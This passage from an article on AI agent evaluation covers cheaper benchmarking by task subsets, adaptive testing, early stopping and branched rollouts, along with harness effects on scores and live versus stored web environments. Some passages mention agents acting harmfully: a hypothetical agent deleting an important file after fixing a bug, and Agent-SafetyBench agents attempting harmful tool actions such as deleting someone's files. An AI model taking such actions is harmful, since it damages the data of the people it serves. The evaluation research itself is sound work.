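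| Agents held out for testing | ρ, best method | ρ, all methods | R², best method | R², all methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, with others from the same harness for selection | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| One agent, with all others for selection | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| All agents in one harness | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| The next agent to arrive, with earlier ones for selection | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
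| A random 20% of agents | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The rankings hold up much better than the scores. For an unseen harness, R² falls from 0.90 to 0.65, while ρ falls only from 0.95 to 0.92. On Online Mind2Web, R² became negative while ρ stayed above 0.90. This can happen when the new harness shifts the relation between the kept tasks and the full benchmark by a similar amount for every agent, as in the example where all three scores were ten points too high.

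The "best method" columns somewhat overstate the results available to an evaluator, who would have to pick a method before seeing the results. Excluding SciCode, the mid-range rule alone reached an average ρ of 0.95 for a single unseen agent, 0.93 for an unseen harness and 0.95 for later arrivals, with 44–70% fewer tasks. Even when ρ is high, some pairs of agents are ranked in the wrong order. With the best methods and an unseen harness, about one pair in ten was reversed, which would be about 19 of the 190 pairs on a leaderboard of 20 agents.

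SciCode had to be excluded because most of its tasks are too hard for most agents, and only four of its 65 tasks fall in the medium-difficulty band. With one attempt per task, four tasks allow only five possible scores, so many of the 24 agents must tie. The rule's average ρ on SciCode was 0.74, and one random choice of four tasks produced a ranking with a correlation of −0.19. The published averages therefore describe benchmarks with enough tasks of medium difficulty.

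The mid-range rule does somewhat better than random selection on average. On the seven other benchmarks, ρ averages 0.94 for mid-range tasks, 0.92 for the same number of the easiest tasks and 0.88 for random tasks. A greedy search, which repeatedly adds whichever task most improves the predicted scores, averages 0.86 because it fits the past agents too closely. On Terminal-Bench, which has the most agents and five attempts per task, random selection does as well as the mid-range rule (0.98). The rule helps most on small or noisy datasets such as Online Mind2Web, where it reaches 0.92, while random subsets average 0.81 and the worst has 0.54.

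*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) also reports that any balanced subset of 40 tasks mostly preserves the ranking of 25 agents. The subset it selected needs 17% of the runs and reaches a ρ of 0.99, but careful selection mainly improved the score estimates.

All these correlations are also somewhat inflated, however the tasks were selected, because the kept tasks are part of the full benchmark. A lucky success on one of them raises both scores. A comparison with a second, independent run of the full benchmark would probably show less agreement.

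### Why this does not contradict the harness results

Hardy and colleagues found that the order of models often changes from one harness to another, whereas Ndzomga found that rankings based on fewer tasks remain reliable with an unseen harness. Both can be true because Ndzomga ranks fixed systems (model plus harness), not models. "Unseen" means that the harness's past results were not used to select the tasks, but the new agent still runs the selected tasks in that harness. A harness that handles errors badly therefore lowers the agent's score on both the selected tasks and the full benchmark.

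Suppose model X scores 60% in one harness and 45% in a second, while model Y scores 50% in the first and 55% in the second. A good subset of the tasks could rank all four model-harness pairs correctly, with a rank correlation of 1, but which model is better would still depend on the harness.

Ndzomga suggests in an appendix that rankings are stable because a harness can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, since it never predicts a model's rank in one harness from its results in another. Anyone choosing a model for a new harness therefore still needs results from several harnesses, although the money saved by running fewer tasks could help pay for them.

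### New agents that are much stronger

The *p* in the information formula is the probability that the agent being tested will succeed, but the mid-range rule uses the pass rate of past agents, which can differ greatly from it. If an average past agent solves a task half the time, a new agent whose ability is three units higher solves it 95% of the time, so the information drops from 0.25 to 0.05. A task that the average past agent solves only 5% of the time is discarded under the rule, but it gives almost the maximum information about the new agent, which solves it about half the time.

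*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods for predicting a new model's benchmark score from at most 50 questions, using 19 question-and-answer and other non-agent benchmarks. When the old and new models had similar abilities, choosing questions at random and fitting a regression to the old models' results gave 37% less error than simply averaging the new model's results on the random questions. When the new models were better than all the old ones, none of the established methods consistently beat the simple average. A correction introduced in the study did, but only by a modest amount.

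*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) improved predictions of the total score by choosing questions that correlate with it but overlap little with one another. The method works well with results from 30 or more past models but poorly with very few, which is a problem for agent benchmarks because full runs are scarce.

In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten benchmarks for agents that operate a desktop computer. They looked for subsets of tasks with the same mix of result patterns as the full benchmark, and required a ρ of at least 0.95 for agents that weren't used to choose the tasks. On OSWorld, 50 of 295 tasks were enough, but on the harder OSWorld 2.0 they needed 52 of 63.

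The 50 OSWorld tasks were selected using nine older or weaker agents. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting and Gemini 3.8 Flash at its low and medium settings all scored 91.6%. On the OSWorld 2.0 subset, GPT-6 Astra scored 76.9% at the same setting, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35.3% at low and 59.9% at medium. The 50 tasks therefore no longer separate agents that differ greatly on harder tasks. The newer agents were not run on the other 245 OSWorld tasks, so it is unclear whether those would have separated them.

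The right subset size can also seem more certain than it is. With 50 tasks, the average error in predicted OSWorld scores was 2.2 percentage points, but with 49 or 51 tasks it was over 4. An evaluator who needs to know whether an agent exceeds a fixed threshold may be better off with a random sample, because its average is an unbiased estimate of the full score, even for an unusually strong agent. But the margin of error is wide. For an agent that solves 70% of tasks, 50 random tasks from a large benchmark give a standard error of about 6.5 points.

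Some evaluators skip whole benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's missing scores from its scores on other benchmarks. Across 84 models, the median model's typical error was 7.6% of the score, or about four points at a score of 50%. Ten models had typical errors of 15% or more. Such predictions cannot reveal a weakness that appears only on the skipped benchmark.

### Adaptive testing

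Adaptive testing deals with strong agents by choosing each task based on the results so far, so a model that keeps succeeding gets harder items. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of item response theory in which each item also has a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The information is then *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), so an item with twice the discrimination gives four times as much information at the same *p*. The procedure starts with an estimate of the model's ability, picks the unused item with the most information at that level, updates the estimate with the result, and repeats until the budget runs out.

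Hofmann and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 models, then tested six other models on six question-and-answer benchmarks over the course of their training. They checked whether a model's estimated ability on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same skill. With ten questions per benchmark, the adaptive test's predictions were off by an average of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an established method that uses a fixed subset of questions. On MMLU, the adaptive test gave steadier and more predictive results than random sampling with fifty times as many questions.

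Agent tests may not benefit as much. Few agent benchmarks have full results from 102 systems, and task difficulties estimated from a handful of systems can be badly off. When Aggarwal and colleagues fitted a simple item response model to eight agents and used it to predict scores from 32 OSWorld tasks, the average error was 8.1 points, compared with 6.0 for random tasks. They used a fixed subset, so the result is evidence about the fitted model, not about adaptive selection. In an adaptive test, evaluators also have to wait for each result before choosing the next task, which is quick for a multiple-choice question but slow for a rollout that takes an hour. They normally run such rollouts in parallel.

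The result is an ability estimate based on different tasks for different agents, so it does not directly show what percentage of tasks an agent solves. The procedure can also miss rare failures. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies it to safety tests, but a test on which a model misbehaves once in 50 attempts has an information value of only 0.02 before discrimination is taken into account. The procedure will tend to skip that test, even if the one failure is what the evaluator most needs to know about. Any reduction in rollouts also makes rare failures easier to miss. A failure that occurs in 1% of rollouts has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 rollouts, but only a 33% chance in 40.

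### Stopping rollouts early

Another way to save money is to run every task but end some rollouts early. Shi and colleagues trained two classifiers on past rollouts, one to estimate the probability that a rollout will succeed and the other to estimate the probability that it will fail. The classifiers use signs such as repeated actions, error messages and, where available, overlap with a reference solution. When either probability reaches a threshold, the software ends the rollout and records the predicted outcome. In one of their examples, an agent fixed a bug at step 23 and spent the remaining 22 steps testing.

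On SWE-bench Verified, with a threshold of 0.95, the method stopped about 35% of rollouts early and saved 26% of the steps. It changed an agent's score by 1.1 percentage points on average and left the ranking of 16 models almost unchanged (ρ = 0.99). Lowering the threshold to 0.75 saved 63% of the steps but raised the average score change to 4.1 points.

An unfamiliar harness makes prediction harder because it changes the order and rhythm of an agent's actions. On Terminal-Bench, at the thresholds Shi and colleagues recommend, the savings were 25% when the classifiers had not seen the model before and 18% when they had not seen the harness. With a new harness, only 69% of the rollouts that the success classifier flagged had succeeded. Shi and colleagues therefore used only the failure classifier for their rankings on Terminal-Bench and on Toolathlon, a test of tool use.

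That choice can only lower scores, since a wrong prediction always turns a success into a failure. In the Terminal-Bench test with new models, agents lost 2.0 points on average, but Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.6 in the OpenHands harness and 3.6 in the Terminus-2 harness. Strong agents have more successes to lose, and they may recover from mistakes that usually ended in failure for the agents in the training data.

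Early stopping also misses anything the agent would have done later. If an agent fixes a bug at step 23 and deletes an important file at step 40, an evaluator who stops at step 23 records a success. *DynSTEER* (2026) criticises this kind of predictor for not explaining why a rollout failed. Shi and colleagues recommend using their method to compare versions during development and running full rollouts for published scores.

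### Reusing the start of a conversation

Repeated rollouts of a customer-service task often begin with the same greeting, identity check and booking lookup. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) describes software that avoids repeating these steps. It saves the conversation, the agent's memory and the database before each reply from the simulated user. A language model then picks the reply that would probably change the agent's behaviour most if replaced, and writes three alternatives. The software restores the state saved before that reply, inserts the alternative least similar to the original, and continues the conversation from there.

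Using τ-bench and its later extension, Nakash and colleagues compared 12 full rollouts per task with eight full rollouts and four branches, which reused the beginning of a rollout and continued from an unusual reply. Replacing four full rollouts with branches raised the number of failed rollouts per 100,000 agent tokens from 13.6 to 16.2, and the number of tasks with at least one failure from 78 to 81. When the branches had no unusual replies, failed rollouts per 100,000 tokens still rose to 15.1, but the number of tasks with a failure fell to 75. Reusing the beginnings therefore saved tokens, and the unusual replies exposed failures on more tasks.

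The method is therefore better at finding rare failures than the other ways of reducing evaluation work, but it makes it harder to estimate how often those failures occur. This is because the branches share a beginning, so they are not independent, and the software deliberately selects unusual replies. An airline could use the method to find requests that its agent mishandles, but would then need ordinary rollouts with realistic customers to estimate how many bookings will go wrong.

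## The harness between model and environment

### One question in two harnesses

In one UniACE experiment, Zhu and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash in two harnesses on the same web-search question from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. The question asks who is headmistress of the school attended by the head coach of the team with the most Olympic titles in women's football. An agent has to find the team (the United States), then the coach (Emma Hayes), the school (Parliament Hill School in London) and the headmistress (Sarah Creasey).

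Both harnesses gave the agent the same search tools and access to the live web, and the agent started with the same three searches in each. In BFCL's own harness it then answered "I do not know", although it had found the coach's name and had 17 of its 20 steps left. In UniACE's harness it kept searching and gave the right answer after five steps, or after eight when the search results had no page excerpts.

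The harnesses differ in several ways that could explain this. BFCL's prompt has three sentences about the format of the final answer, and it gives "I do not know" as an acceptable answer. UniACE's prompt is about 120 lines long and includes a worked example with several searches. BFCL ends the rollout as soon as the model writes plain text instead of calling a tool. UniACE's harness ends it only when the model calls a special final-answer tool, and after a failed action it prompts the model to try a different approach. Because all of these differed at once, the comparison can't show which of them mattered, and with only a handful of rollouts on one question, chance could also have affected the result.

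### What a harness determines

The prompt mixes the benchmark's own instructions with procedure that the harness adds. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with the same first author as UniACE, separates the two. For example, an airline's refund policy is part of the task, but a worked example of how to search is part of the harness, and an agent may pass only with that example.

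Some harnesses also require the model to plan. Between steps, UniACE's harness has it list the facts it knows, those it still needs and the steps it has left. In the Oslo booking task, a model that has to list missing facts would probably notice that it hasn't asked when the customer needs to arrive. Without that prompt, the same model might book the cheapest flight, which leaves in the afternoon, and fail the task.

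The tool format determines how the model must express an action. In AgentBench's original database tasks, the model writes its action as text in a prescribed layout. When UniACE replaced this text with structured tool calls, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 36.7% to 63.3%. The transcripts suggest that most of the gain came from fewer parsing failures. The format can't always be the same across models. OpenAI's strict mode requires a tool's description to mark every parameter as required, and Gemini accepts only part of the usual description language, so an evaluator may need slightly different versions of a tool for different providers.

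The harness has to turn the model's output into a call. It can reject a malformed call, repair it, or return an error and let the model try again. It also has to handle answers cut off by the output limit. Liu and Han (2026) compared three coding harnesses in *What Does a Harness Buy?* and found that Qwen3.8-27B solved 8 to 9 percentage points fewer tasks in OpenCode than in the other two. Many of its answers had been cut off, and OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue.

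How a harness manages memory matters most in long rollouts. mini-SWE-agent resends the whole history and stops when it no longer fits in the context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. Claude Code and OpenCode shorten the history automatically by summarizing. A long repair can fail in mini-SWE-agent for lack of space, or in the other two because the summary left out a detail the agent needed later. The timing of the summary also matters. Terminus 2, the standard harness of Terminal-Bench, by default summarizes when fewer than 8,000 tokens of space remain. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raised this threshold to 131,000 tokens for two models after finding that the summary sometimes came too late to leave room for another turn.

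The harness uses up part of the agent's allotted time or steps. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a standard harness always waited a fixed time after typing into the terminal. These waits took up a quarter to a third of the allotted time, and about a fifth of rollouts ran out of time. A modified version continued as soon as a command finished, which left the model more time to work on the same task.

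### Seven benchmarks in one harness

UniACE shows how much scores can shift when all of this changes together. Zhu and colleagues put seven benchmarks into one harness, kept the original tasks and success criteria, and compared the results with the originals' published scores. The models are old, so the table shows how sensitive scores are but not how well current models perform.

| Tasks | Model | Original score | Score in UniACE |
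|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, database | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| AgentBench, web shopping | Llama-2-70B | 5.6% | 54.9% |
| AgentBench, card game | Llama-2-70B | 21.3% | 0.6% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | GPT-4.1-mini | 48.9% | 69.3% |
| MultiAgentBench, bargaining | Llama-3.1-70B | 72.1% | 38.4% |

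On the τ-bench retail tasks, GPT-4o went from 41 points ahead of GPT-3.5-Turbo to 27 points behind it. Based on the transcripts, Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo more often wrote short calls that the harness could execute directly. GPT-4o wrote more text around its calls, which delayed them or broke the format. They didn't test this by changing the format alone.

Changes of over 30 points are much larger than the 2 to 6 points by which identical runs differed in Bjarnason and colleagues' SWE-bench experiments. But they can't be attributed to the harness alone, because the UniACE team also rewrote the tools, rebuilt the simulated customers and converted MultiAgentBench's scores to a new scale, and its main web-search results come from stored pages instead of the live web. A higher score also doesn't always mean more skill. GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 10.8% to 38.0% on τ-bench's airline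 tasks, but an agent that returned empty responses also scored 38% on the original version.

The UniACE paper states that each agent may take at most 20 steps, yet several of its averages are higher. Most of the discrepancy arises because the reported number adds up the steps of every agent in the task, and the simulated customer in τ²-bench counts as an agent. DeepSeek-V3.2's average of 34.6 steps on telecom tasks is therefore possible if the agent and the customer can each take 20.

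This doesn't explain the results on AgentBench, where only one agent acts. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 27.0 steps in the card game and Llama-2-70B averaged 21.0 in web shopping, both above the 20-step limit. The paper doesn't explain why, so readers can't assume that the limit applied to every result in it. This matters because reaching the limit was a common cause of failure. When Zhu and colleagues had a language model label the causes of failed rollouts, it made up 32.4% of the labels for GPT-5-mini and 24.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

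### When working tools lower a safety score

UniACE also includes Agent-SafetyBench, which tests whether agents do harmful things with their tools. The safety score is the percentage of interactions that a judging model classifies as safe. Zhu and colleagues kept the original judge and its prompt, but the scores still fell. Llama-3.1-70B dropped from 31.2% to 21.0%, and Qwen2.5-72B from 37.3% to 22.9%.

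The likely reason is that more tool calls worked. An agent that tries to delete someone's files but formats the tool call incorrectly deletes nothing, and the judge may classify the interaction as safe. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in 80 of 100 tasks. If the harness fails to parse 16 of these attempts and the judge counts them as safe, the agent's safety score is 36%. The same agent scores 20% in a harness that parses every call.

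This explanation is again based on reading transcripts. Zhu and colleagues also fixed some of the benchmark's tools, which had crashed on malformed data, and the fixes may have allowed more actions to succeed under any harness. Either way, a high safety score can come from an agent that behaves well or from one that can't get its tools to work. Reporting how many tool calls succeeded alongside the score makes it easier to tell the two apart.

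### A harness gap that shrank with more time

The strongest evidence about what causes a harness effect comes from the Terminal-Bench audit by Buchanan and colleagues. They ran OpenAI's models in both Terminus 2 and Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness. With the standard time limits, GPT-5.4's accuracy was about 20 points lower in Terminus 2 than in Codex, and GPT-5.4 mini's was about 30 points lower. An earlier abstract of the audit, *Benchmarks as Software* by Buchanan, Linderman and Ré, gives the largest drop as 29.9 points.

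Buchanan and colleagues then multiplied the time limits by 32. The gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. They conclude that the harnesses differed mostly in speed, and that the slower one did not prevent the models from solving the tasks.

Across the audit, more than half of the rollouts that failed under the standard limits had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code, but the harnesses ran different models, so their shares are not directly comparable. The analysis excludes the roughly 27% of all rollouts that failed because of infrastructure problems.

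Buchanan and colleagues tested the longer limits on only some of the agents because of the expense. The limits are also very generous, since 15 minutes would become eight hours. Someone waiting for a server to be repaired would still prefer the faster system, so the gap matters to users even though the experiment explains much of it.

Public leaderboards show differences of a similar size. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, examined Terminal-Bench 2.0 submissions, which had to keep the official time limits. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from 59.4% in Gemini CLI to 80.2% in a harness called TongAgents, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 58.0% in Claude Code to 76.4% in Meta-Harness. These gaps are between the best and worst of several submissions, so they overstate the effect of a typical change of harness. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, in entries from May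 and June 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2, a gap not much larger than the margin of error of about two points on each score.

### Comparing a new harness with a second run

A difference between two harnesses means little if running one of them twice gives a difference of the same size. Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, and also repeated runs without changing anything. In the median comparison on the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did running the same harness again.

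They also ran four of the models on about 445 other tasks, which allow more precise estimates. For eight of the 12 pairwise differences between harnesses, the 90% interval lay entirely within 5 points of zero. Claude Code, which sends the model the most text per step, and mini-SWE-agent, which sends the least, differed by only 0.2 points on average.

Larger effects appeared for particular models, but in both directions. OpenCode was the worst harness for Qwen3.8-27B but the best for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, where it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent over two runs. That is a difference of six or seven tasks, and with only 45 tasks, a test would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time. The cost of a harness also depended on the model. For some models, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, and for another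 it cost three to four times as much.

These results probably differ from those of UniACE and Terminal-Bench because Liu and Han compared finished products on a familiar kind of task, and those harnesses differ less in what they allow the model to do. The largest effects elsewhere seem to come from specific obstacles, such as a format that a model can't write reliably or a time limit that a slow harness can't meet. Poor setup can also be an obstacle. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. An evaluator who saw only the first score could easily have blamed the harness or the model.

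### The case for one shared harness

The main argument for UniACE is that it uses one harness for every model, so differences between harnesses can't explain differences in scores. Many comparisons across benchmarks combine results from separate packages, each with its own prompts, parser and retry rules. A model may therefore look weak at one kind of work only because it is a poor fit for the package used to test it.

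A shared harness also makes token use easier to compare. On AgentBench's lateral-thinking puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash scored 32.3% and GPT-5-mini 27.3% in UniACE's harness. Gemini read about 1.5 million tokens per task and GPT-5-mini about 45,000. Since the harness and tools were the same, the difference in tokens must come largely from how the models worked on the puzzles. In some transcripts, Gemini kept returning to ideas it had already tried.

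One objection to a shared harness is that it measures how well each model suits that harness. UniACE's results support this. Llama-2-70B was never trained to call tools and had to write its calls in a format described in the prompt, so small formatting mistakes could make it fail. For DeepSeek-V3.2, 37.8% of the failure labels were for parsing failures and 31.8% for poor reasoning. Its low scores may partly reflect an unsuitable format.

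The problem may be worse for models trained with a particular harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on rollouts from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while untuned models varied far less. Testing such a model in a shared harness could penalize it even if every customer will use it in the harness it was trained for. Running each model in its developer's harness instead shows what customers will get but can't separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

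### Saying what is being compared

Zhu, Sun and colleagues reply that both kinds of test are legitimate but measure different things. Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on a benchmark. If both ran in the same harness, the scores compare the models in that harness. If each ran in a harness tuned for it, the scores compare two complete agents, and the four-point difference may not be due to the models.

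The position paper therefore asks evaluators to declare a candidate boundary and a condition policy. The candidate boundary separates what the evaluator is comparing from the conditions around it. If the candidate is a model, the prompt, memory and parser lie outside the boundary and should be the same for every model, but if it is a complete agent, they lie inside and may differ. The condition policy states whether the evaluator keeps everything outside the boundary fixed or deliberately varies it. Combining the two declarations gives four kinds of evaluation.

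| Candidate | Outside conditions fixed | Outside conditions varied |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which model does better in this harness? | Does the result hold in other harnesses, environments or budgets? |
| Complete agent | Which agent does better under the same external rules? | Does the result hold when the environment or budget changes? |

The boundary drawn around the system being evaluated affects what counts as a test of robustness. When that system is the model alone, rewording the system prompt tests whether the model's result holds under different conditions. But a complete agent includes the prompt, so rewording it creates a different agent.

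Before publishing a score, an evaluator should answer four questions:

1. Is the candidate a model in a reference harness or a complete agent?
2. Which parts are fixed, which belong to the candidate, and which does the evaluator vary systematically?
3. Does the result compare candidates under one set of conditions, or show how stable a result is across several?
4. Which other results come from compatible candidates and conditions?

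In the Terminal-Bench audit, running GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini in Terminus 2 compares models, while running GPT-5.4 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code compares complete agents. Running GPT-5.4 in both Codex and Terminus 2, with short and long time limits, tests how much the model's score changes with the harness and the time limit. All three comparisons could use the same tasks and checker, but combining them in one ranking would mix results that measure different things.

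Zhu, Sun and colleagues also argue that separate rankings would protect innovation, because a developer who invents a better memory system would get credit in the ranking of complete agents without making the underlying model look more capable. They recommend running some of the same candidates in the old and new versions when a benchmark or harness changes, to see whether scores and rankings still match.

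The proposal clarifies the claim behind a score, but it doesn't make a shared harness neutral, as the position paper acknowledges. If DeepSeek-V3.2 often fails because of the tool format, "it scored lower in this harness" is true but of little use to a company with a different harness. Such a company needs results from several harnesses, as the HAL data showed.

The proposal also relies partly on judgment, because Zhu, Sun and colleagues allow conditions that are matched in meaning where identical ones are impossible. If two providers require different descriptions of the same tool, for example, someone has to decide whether the two descriptions are equally easy to use. The position paper notes that the right standard depends on the field.

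### What benchmark papers disclose

A reader can answer the four questions only if the evaluator has published the details. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model that differed by about ten points. The two reports used different harnesses, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi could not tell after an afternoon of reading whether the scores were comparable.

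One study scored eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA and AgentBench, and four that introduced static ones, such as MMLU. It gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of five areas, for missing, partial or full disclosure. The average was 0.38 for the agent papers and 0.66 for the static ones.

| Area | Agent papers | Static papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks used and checker | 0.56 | 1.00 |
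| Harness, including prompt, tools, stopping rule and environment image | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings, such as sampling method and date of the run | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types and numbers of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |

None of the eight agent papers fully disclosed its harness. Seven described it in part, but none identified the exact software image in which the agent ran. Some gave a label for the image, but a maintainer can later attach the same label to a changed image. None of the eight reported the tokens, time or money its evaluation used.

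The gap between agent and static papers comes mainly from the reporting of costs, benchmark versions and failures. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness category lowers the agent papers' average, since static papers don't have to meet it. But by their own figures, removing the category would lower that average from 0.38 to 0.36.

A single auditor scored each paper once, and some of the scores are debatable. SWE-bench got 0 for its harness because its first experiments had no real agent. If the auditor had marked that category as not applicable, the paper's average would have been 0.25 instead of 0.20. AgentBench got 0 for cost although it reports the number of model calls. For two other papers, the auditor had only the abstract and the public code repository. The sample has only 12 papers, so the averages don't describe the whole field. The audit also covers only the papers that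 introduced the benchmarks, so it doesn't measure how well later papers describe their own agents.

Even a careful evaluator may find some details hard to disclose. Epoch AI's *terminal bench* page lists scores for combinations of model and harness because the harness can affect the result. But Epoch notes that some harnesses set or change the model's reasoning effort during a task in ways that an outside evaluator can neither correct nor fully determine. A harness's name is also not enough to identify it, because versions change quickly. Liu and Han cite a count that popular coding harnesses release more than two new versions a day, and their own experiments used several versions of Claude Code.

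## Fixed copies, simulations and the live world

Two evaluators using the same model and harness can get different scores if one lets the agent search today's web and the other gives it pages saved last year. Evaluators can supply the websites, data and services an agent uses in four ways. With live access, the agent uses real websites and services. A snapshot is a stored copy of pages or data. A replica, such as WebArena's shop, is working software that stands in for a real site. In a model-simulated environment, a language model writes the replies that a tool or website would give.

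An airline, for example, could test its agent on its real booking site, on saved copies of the site's pages, on a test site with its own database, or with a language model that makes up plausible search results.

| Source of the outside world | Main cost | What others can repeat | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live access | Slow runs and constant upkeep of the tasks | The instructions, but not the pages or search results | Control over what the agent sees |
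| Snapshot | Collecting and checking the pages once | Every page, and every search if the search program is fixed too | Later changes, and any page that nobody stored |
| Replica | Building each site and filling it with data | The starting state and the effect of each action | The variety and clutter of real sites |
| Model simulation | A model call for every reply | The prompt and the model, although replies may vary | Any guarantee that replies follow the real system's rules |

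*WebForge* (2026) describes the choice as a conflict between realism, reproducibility and scalability, and argues that no existing benchmark achieves all three.

### How live tests drift

Tasks on live websites expire. *WebCanvas* (2024) rechecked 780 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of recorded tasks on real sites, and found that 96 (12%) no longer worked. *WebForge* reports that this happened within one year. These tasks came from the original Mind2Web, not its live version, Online Mind2Web.

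*Back to Basics* (2026) removed 20 of the 300 Online Mind2Web tasks because nine sites blocked the testers' network. Bot checks also became more frequent as requests from one address increased, so the testers ran only one rollout at a time on each site and waited two minutes before the next. Such limits make it hard to save time by running many rollouts in parallel.

Removing tasks can change an agent's score even when the agent stays the same. The same testers dropped 107 of the 643 tasks in WebVoyager, a test on 15 live websites, because the tasks were outdated or seemed impossible from their network. One agent's score rose from 60.3% to 69.2%. The judge had accepted its answers on 17 of the dropped tasks, so either some of those tasks were feasible or the judge accepted wrong answers.

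*Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) found that one team had excluded 55 WebVoyager tasks as impossible, though many were only difficult. Another had made tasks easier, for example by asking for a recipe with at least 4.5 stars instead of five. Two WebVoyager scores may therefore come from noticeably different tests.

A finished rollout's score can fall as the web changes. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a judge checks each claim in an agent's answer against the current version of the page the agent cited. The same rollouts on 77 tasks scored 68.98% at first, 63.01% when judged 20 days later and 61.42% after 30 days. The ranking of the agents stayed largely stable.

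A fixed reference answer can go out of date when the live website changes. *WebFovea* (2026) examined 100 tasks on live sites. In 13 of them, the reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition of the quantity. Another 16 sites were unreachable. Across all its versions, the agent solved about 55 tasks at least once, so well over half of the remaining failures may have had little to do with its ability.

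Evaluators can reduce this drift through regular maintenance. *PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark of personalized web tasks, first replays recorded clicks on the live site, which requires no language model. It keeps a task if at least three replays reach the expected final page. Otherwise, a capable model attempts a version of the task that explicitly names the target, and the maintainers try to repair tasks that fail both checks. Replaying clicks doesn't confirm that the reference answer is still right, because details on the page, such as a price, may have changed. *WebFovea* recommends storing a dated screenshot as evidence for each answer.

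Testing on live websites is also a slow way to measure how well agents cope with change. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that websites usually take a long time to change meaningfully, so evaluators would have to keep repeating the test. If a score fell, they would also have to work out whether a new layout, new data or a bot check caused the drop.

### The same models on live and stored pages

In UniACE, Zhu and colleagues ran four pairs of tests in the same harness. One test in each pair used live web access and the other used snapshots. The tasks were BFCL's web-search questions and MultiAgentBench's research tasks.

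| Tasks | Model | Live score | Snapshot score | Tokens read per task, live | Tokens read per task, snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL web search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% | 126,900 | 16,900 |
| BFCL web search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% | 66,200 | 36,800 |
| MultiAgentBench research | Llama-3.1-70B | 26.3% | 33.3% | 141,500 | 51,700 |
| MultiAgentBench research | GPT-4o-mini | 30.6% | 68.3% | 181,300 | 184,400 |

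All four scores were higher on snapshots, but by very different amounts. On web search, Gemini's lead over Qwen shrank from 46.5 points to 19.5. On research, GPT-4o-mini's lead over Llama grew from 4.3 points to 35. The order didn't change within either pair, but two models per benchmark provide only weak evidence that rankings are stable.

The transcripts suggest three causes. Some reference pages had disappeared when sites were updated. Some sites detected automated visitors and returned empty or garbled text. The live tools returned useful text along with advertisements and menus, which used up the agent's token budget.

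For one question, the agent had to name the current headmaster of the school that the president of the Philippines attended. The question identifies the country by its chicken-shaped building. In the snapshot, the agent found a page on the school's website that named Stuart McPherson. On the live web, the school's site blocked every request, so the agent turned to other sources. Some of them named McPherson's announced successor, and the agent reached the step limit without a definite answer.

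Another question required the agent to name China's richest billionaire in April 2025 according to Forbes. The reference answer is Zhang Yiming. A live search returned a Wikipedia excerpt based on an older ranking, and the agent gave the name at the top of that ranking. In a second version of the test, the search results had no excerpts, so the agent had to open the pages itself. The Forbes website repeatedly blocked access, and at step 20 the agent gave a third name, from the only relevant article it could open.

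Page lengths illustrate the third cause. A live copy of a Wikipedia article on tea had about 13,000 characters and began with a long series of menus, while a stored Forbes record had 176. These are different pages, so the figures don't measure how much a snapshot shortens the same text.

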